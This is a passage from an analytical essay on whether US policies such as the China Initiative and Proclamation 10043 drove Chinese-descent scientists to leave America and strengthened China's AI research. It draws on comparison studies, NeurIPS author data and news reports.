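The forum's survey also shows how hard it is to separate the Initiative's effect from that of wider hostility. Respondents chose government investigations (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost equally often as reasons for feeling unsafe. In a statistical model that allowed for rank, field and other factors, respondents who did not feel safe as researchers had about twice the odds of having considered leaving. Those who experienced occasional insults outside work also had about twice the odds, and those who experienced frequent insults had about three times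 the odds. Fear of doing research still mattered after the model accounted for insults, so public hostility alone does not explain why respondents considered leaving. But prosecutions and public hostility may both have contributed to the same person's decision.

### Studies with comparison groups

A better way to isolate a policy's effect is to compare people it affected with similar people it did not. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) does this for the NIH inquiries. It compares 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not in China. It measures how the gap between the two groups changed after 2018. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in laboratories, cancels out.

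Scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The declines were no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that fear spread well beyond the people under investigation. In 12 interviews, scientists described giving up Chinese partners, equipment and sources of graduate students. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed the laboratory.

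The main alternative explanation is the pandemic, which disrupted work with China more than work with many other countries. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap began to change in 2019, before COVID-19, but papers from 2019 kept collecting citations in 2020 and later, so the timing does not rule out the pandemic. The team also found larger declines in fields that depend more on NIH money, which the pandemic does not obviously explain. But the declines were even more closely related to how much a field collaborated with China, which closed borders could also explain.

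The study describes its evidence on emigration as only suggestive. Scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely than the comparison group to move abroad after 2018, but few people in either group moved. This comparison is closer to a controlled test than Xie's count, but it measures the effect on scientists with Chinese collaborators, fewer than a third of whom had Asian surnames.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looked at students, whom counts of departures miss. The researchers used online CVs from about 129,000 people around the world who started science doctorates between 2008 and 2019. From 2016 on, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely than others to choose an American university, a drop of 15% relative to the average for all students. Among graduates of top universities, the drop was 5.7 points. The researchers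 roughly estimate that 5,760 fewer Chinese students started US doctorates between 2016 and 2019. Chinese students who did study in America became about 4% less likely to take their first job there.

These effects appeared too early for the Initiative, which began in November 2018, to be their main cause, and the data end before Proclamation 10043. Flynn and colleagues attribute them to a wider sense of hostility that began around Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They found a similar change among ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China, and larger falls in Chinese applications and enrolment in Republican-leaning states. The study is therefore good evidence that politics deterred Chinese students, but weaker evidence that any particular policy did. Prosecutions and visa bans may have added to existing fear.

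The team found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 10% more likely to "exit", meaning to stop publishing. Many of those who stopped may never have left the country.

### Departures since 2021

The newest count covers only professors. According to preliminary figures from researchers at Princeton and Harvard, reported by the Wall Street Journal in November 2026, 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent gave up their US affiliations for ones in other countries, including China, between 2022 and 2026. In *华裔科学家正加速“叛离”美国，中国接得住吗？*, a column for the Chinese news site iFeng, Hu Xijin (2026) took this as proof that scientists are leaving in batches.

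The 668 departures average roughly 140 professors a year. This rate cannot be compared with the 2,621 departures in 2021, which include people who had only been students in America. Showing that more professors are leaving than before would require the same count for the years before 2018. *Coming Home*, an article from the Washington think tank ICAS, lists 50 departures of tenure-track scholars in the first half of 2025. That is a slower pace than 140 a year, though the two counts may define a departure differently.

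Other published figures measure different things. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, an SCCEI brief from 2026, counts 1,409 scientists returning to China in 2022, up from 31 in 2004. These figures include returnees from all countries, with a little over half coming from the United States over the whole period. The study covers only a set of elite journals. CNN counted at least 85 scientists who had left US jobs for full-time posts in China since early 2024, more than half of them in 2025. Sing Tao Daily's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026) rightly warns against adding these figures together.

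Most of the 668 scientists left after the Justice Department ended the Initiative. Some may have decided to leave while it was running, or still felt at risk after it ended. But the later they left, the more likely it is that other causes contributed.

### Other reasons to leave

For a few scientists, the link between the policies and their departure is clear. Xiaoxing Xi, the physicist whom the government wrongly accused in 2015, told Chemistry World he had met former US-based researchers in China who had lost their jobs after being prosecuted and were now doing productive work there. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist convicted under the Initiative, has since joined China's Tsinghua University. But there were too few prosecutions to account for more than a small part of the yearly departures.

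China's own attractions probably explain much more of the long-term rise than US policies do. Based on the percentages in the SCCEI brief, moves to China quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, from about 430 to 1,760 a year, while moves to all other countries less than doubled, from about 470 to 860. Fear of American prosecutors should have sent more people to Canada or Singapore as well, so the much faster growth in moves to China suggests that China itself was attracting scientists.

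Money is part of why scientists leave, but not always as salaries. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education, in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), that pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times what Chinese technology firms offer. Lee put more weight on large research budgets, the chance to do frontier work in China and the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that many Asians face in America. But the appeal of China cannot explain Flynn's finding that students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries and did not stay at home in greater numbers.

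Family also influences scientists' decisions to leave, but it rarely appears in the data. Liu Jun, a statistician, left a tenured post at Harvard for Tsinghua in 2025. According to Hu's account of the Wall Street Journal interview, the pay was no better, but Liu wanted to be near his mother and to build a new department. He accepted shortly before Trump won the 2024 election. Guancha's *哈佛顶尖教授加盟清华，“希望吸引更多在美人才回中国”* (2026) adds that he hopes to recruit others who want to live closer to ageing parents. Liu also said that anti-Chinese feeling in America had made it very hard for scientists in the two countries to work together. Neither "push" nor "pull" fully describes his move.

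Cuts to American research funding since 2025 have made the causes even harder to separate. Sing Tao Daily reports that more than 1,900 scientists signed an open letter against the cuts in March 2025 and 16 states sued the federal government in May. The cuts threaten laboratories regardless of their leaders' ancestry. Omar Yaghi, a Nobel-winning chemist who is not of Chinese descent, resigned from Berkeley in 2025 and took a post in China. When *Scientific American* asked him about the state of American science, he talked about the loss of funding.

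## Whether China's AI research gained

Chinese AI research has grown stronger by most measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, credits China with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American organisations still released more notable models in 2025, 50 compared with China's 30.

US policy could have contributed to any gain by driving established researchers back to China, persuading new graduates of American universities to go home, or keeping students from leaving China at all. There is much more evidence of researchers staying in China than of established ones returning.

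### Established researchers mostly stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample of authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The sample included 100 researchers who had undergraduate degrees from China and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Sheehan told KrASIA that the result was "honestly quite surprising".

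Those six years included most of the China Initiative, the start of Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic, yet the group lost only about 2% of its members a year. With a sample of 100, the true share that moved to China could be from about 6% to 17%. The study classifies people by where their employer has its headquarters, so someone who transferred to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. It has no comparison group to show how many of the ten would have left anyway. But even if US policy caused all ten moves, it drove only a tenth of these researchers to China.

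One reason may be that many AI researchers work in industry. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 were at companies, where researchers seldom apply for federal grants and so have few disclosure forms on which they could make mistakes. Another 40 were professors, who were more exposed to the risks that had frightened scientists in other fields.

China may have gained more than a headcount suggests, because the ten who moved there were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

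### Zhu, Yang and Yao

People often cite three well-known researchers as examples of America's loss. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher, left UCLA in 2020 to set up a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yao Shunyu, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined the Chinese technology company Tencent in 2025.

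It isn't clear that US policy drove any of them out. Zhu left while the Initiative was running, so it may have influenced him, but the reason he has given in interviews is that China offered resources he could never have had in America. Sheehan and Zhuang give no motive for Yang's return. Yao is not known to have blamed visas or prosecutions. He is easy to confuse with a physicist of the same name who left the AI company Anthropic in 2025, partly over its statements about China, and joined Google DeepMind.

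Business opportunities alone may lead founders like Yang to build their companies in China. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, describes a growing belief among Chinese entrepreneurs that opportunities are better at home than in Silicon Valley.

### More researchers, and more of them in China

The evidence on younger researchers comes from a larger study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang classified more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 by where they took their first degree and where they worked. They found that by 2025 more worked in China than in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share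 working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

China's share can grow because a larger percentage of the world's top researchers come from China, or because a larger percentage of those researchers work there. Multiplying the two percentages gives Chinese-origin researchers working in China as a share of all authors. The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang.

| NeurIPS | Chinese-origin share of authors | Part of them working in China | Product | China's share of all authors |
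|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% | 27% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% | 41% |

The product rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2025. If the part working in China had stayed at 57%, the larger pool would have raised the product from 26% to 32%, about half of the increase. Growth in the part working in China alone would also have raised it to about 32%, so the two causes were about equally important.

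US policy is unlikely to explain the growth of the pool. The pool includes researchers with a Chinese first degree wherever they work, so keeping someone in China doesn't make it larger. The growth also began long before the Initiative. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 14% in 2009 to a quarter in 2018, helped by new AI programmes at second-tier universities. China also awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

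But the share working in China affected the ranking. If it had stayed at 57% and everyone else in the pool had gone to the United States, the US would have had about 41% of the authors in 2025 and China about 34%, almost exactly the reverse of what happened.

The size of the American decline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share in 2022 at 42%, which would make the fall 8 points instead of 12. The data also cover only researchers who publish at NeurIPS. According to Stanford HAI, the leading American laboratories have become more secretive about how they train their models. If their staff also publish fewer papers, some of the apparent decline comes from researchers dropping out of the data.

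### Visa limits or China's job market

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese-origin researchers work in China because of tighter American visa rules and a booming AI industry at home. Ma called that industry "formidable" and described the shift as a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

The timing fits the visa explanation, since many of the Chinese doctoral students who published at NeurIPS 2025 would have chosen a university after the proclamation took effect on 1 June 2020. But the pandemic disrupted travel for the same students, and the trend began before both. The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* traces a steady decline in America's retention of top AI researchers back to 2009.

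A rough calculation suggests that the proclamation caused less than half of the change. The rise from 57% to 69% amounts to about 1,750 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The CSET researchers' estimate implies that the proclamation blocks around 1,000 doctoral students a year across all the sciences, or 5,000 over the five intakes from 2020 to 2024. If one in five of them had gone into AI and every one had published at NeurIPS 2025, the proclamation would account for 1,000 of the 1,750. Most doctoral students do not have a NeurIPS paper in any given year, so about 330 is more realistic, or a fifth of the change. This estimate leaves out blocked master's students and people put off by the general hostility.

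Comparing universities would give a better answer. If visa refusals are the main cause, the share of graduates staying in China should have risen much more at the 11 universities on CSET's list than at elite universities that are not on it, such as Tsinghua and Peking. If the job market is the main cause, the share should have risen by similar amounts in both groups.

The job market probably matters more. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI, but researchers can now do that work there, without moving abroad or working in a second language. China also has less need for returnees to train the next generation. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) describes a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford that found China now produces frontier-model researchers who have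 never trained, worked or published abroad.

It is harder to say how many new Chinese graduates of American universities are returning to China. The 69% combines people who never left China with people who returned after studying abroad. Flynn and colleagues found only a small drop in the share of Chinese graduates who took a first job in America, but their data cover all the sciences and end in 2019.

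### How to read the migration figures

News reports have often misunderstood the Carnegie study's 30-to-1 ratio. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved from the United States to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also described that one researcher as having made "the opposite journey".

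The ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with the number of US-origin researchers in China. Yang Zhilin belongs to neither group, because he has a Chinese first degree and works in China. A thousand more returnees like him would lower the ratio only by reducing the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but there are so few US-origin researchers in China (about 50 in the 2025 sample) that a few dozen people moving could explain much of the difference between the two years.

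Chinese-origin researchers make up a growing share of AI researchers in the United States, even though a shrinking share of them work there. KrASIA gives their share of top researchers at American organisations as 38% in 2022, and Ma and Yang report that it has since risen four points, to about 42%. Multiplying these figures by the US share of all NeurIPS authors puts Chinese-origin researchers in America at about 18% of authors in 2022 and 14% in 2025. Over the same period, Chinese-origin researchers worldwide grew from 46% to 57% of authors, so the share of them working in America fell from roughly 38% to 25%.

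Researchers of non-Chinese origin account for most of the decline in the US share of authors. On these figures, those working in the United States fell from about 29% of all authors to 20%, which is why the Chinese-origin share of US researchers could still rise.

The number of Chinese-origin researchers working in America has not necessarily fallen. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many, so 14% of authors represents many more people in 2025 than in 2019.

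### The 89% fall in arrivals

The AI Index appears to conflict with the Carnegie study. It ranks the United States first in AI talent, but reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

America's rank depends on the people already there, while the 89% refers to new arrivals, and a country can keep a large lead for years after people stop coming. The ranking also leaves out China, because Zeki, the company that supplied the data, tracks talent only outside it. The index counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States and about 50,500 in India, which comes second. Digital Science, a research-data company whose database includes China, counts 51,000 active AI researchers there and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The American totals are so far apart that the two companies must define an AI researcher very differently.

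Stanford HAI also reports that arrivals fell by 80% in the last year. If so, they were still at about 55% of their 2017 level before that drop, and nearly half of the total fall since 2017 came long after the Initiative ended. Some of the latest drop may disappear as recent movers update their online profiles. The United States still gained more AI talent than it lost in 2025, but its net gain was less than a tenth of the 2022 peak.

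The figure covers all nationalities, so it is weak evidence about China's gains. Someone who didn't move to America might be working in Toronto or Bangalore.

### What returnees add

Returnees could help China through their own research and by improving the work of the scientists around them. Ru and colleagues (2026), in a study summarised by Stanford SCCEI, tested the second effect with more than 600,000 papers published in elite journals between 2003 and 2022. They looked at scientists in China who already had coauthors abroad and then wrote a first paper with a returnee. A citation-based measure of the quality of these scientists' work rose by about 8% in that year and about 15% three years later. Because these scientists already worked with people abroad, the gain probably reflects something more specific than international contact, such as the returnee's expertise or knowledge of how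 elite journals work.

The team also linked one additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain in quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. That is a very large effect for one person, and returnees may not account for all of it. Universities that attract them may also be hiring other good scientists and buying better equipment, which would raise quality anyway.

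The journals cover chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and the findings may not apply to AI, since they differ even among those fields. Returning chemists went on to outperform similar scientists who stayed in America, while returning life scientists fell behind their counterparts there. AI researchers publish many of their methods and much of their code, so Chinese laboratories can learn a lot without hiring anyone from abroad. But the leading American companies no longer publish how they train their best models, and someone who has worked on one knows things that no paper contains. A returnee from such a company may be more useful to a Chinese laboratory than a returning professor.

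The policies that may have sent some scientists home also damaged US-China collaboration, which has helped Chinese research as well as American. Some American scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had given up Chinese partners, and those partners lost the collaboration too. China's net gain is therefore smaller than the contribution of its returnees.

### The argument over repealing Proclamation 10043

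In the November 2026 Washington Post article, Ma called on the United States to repeal the proclamation. According to 凤凰网's summary, Ma argued that America's rapid progress in AI depends heavily on talent from China. Half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list cited in the summary, and 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to the same summary.

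Others have argued more broadly for openness. An earlier Carnegie Endowment working paper called the visa restrictions "overly broad" for their aim of stopping technology transfer. The Quincy Institute argues that limiting access may weaken China but risks weakening America's supply of talent more. ChinaFile says that Chinese doctoral graduates ease labour shortages in fields such as AI.

The best reply is that the proclamation does not apply to most of these people, because it uses a test of military ties. The success of Chinese researchers at Meta and OpenAI does not show that American AI research depends on graduates of the Seven Sons. AI also has military uses, and Trump accused China in a June 2025 proclamation of "using visiting students to collect information at elite universities" (quoted in Reason, 2025).

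The benefits of repeal may also be modest. Under the generous assumptions used above, the proclamation kept 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors in China. Moving all of them to the United States would shift four percentage points of the total and put America narrowly ahead, 38% to 37%. Under the more realistic estimate, the shift would be only about one point. Repeal would not affect the growth of the Chinese talent pool or the appeal of jobs in China.

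This reply is a stronger argument against repealing the order without replacing it than for keeping the current rule, which relies heavily on the names of universities. In AI, the most valuable secrets are usually inside companies, which can check people before giving them access. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. If the government relied on such checks, a graduate of the Harbin Institute of Technology could take an American doctorate in openly published machine learning and would face closer scrutiny only when applying to work on an unreleased model.
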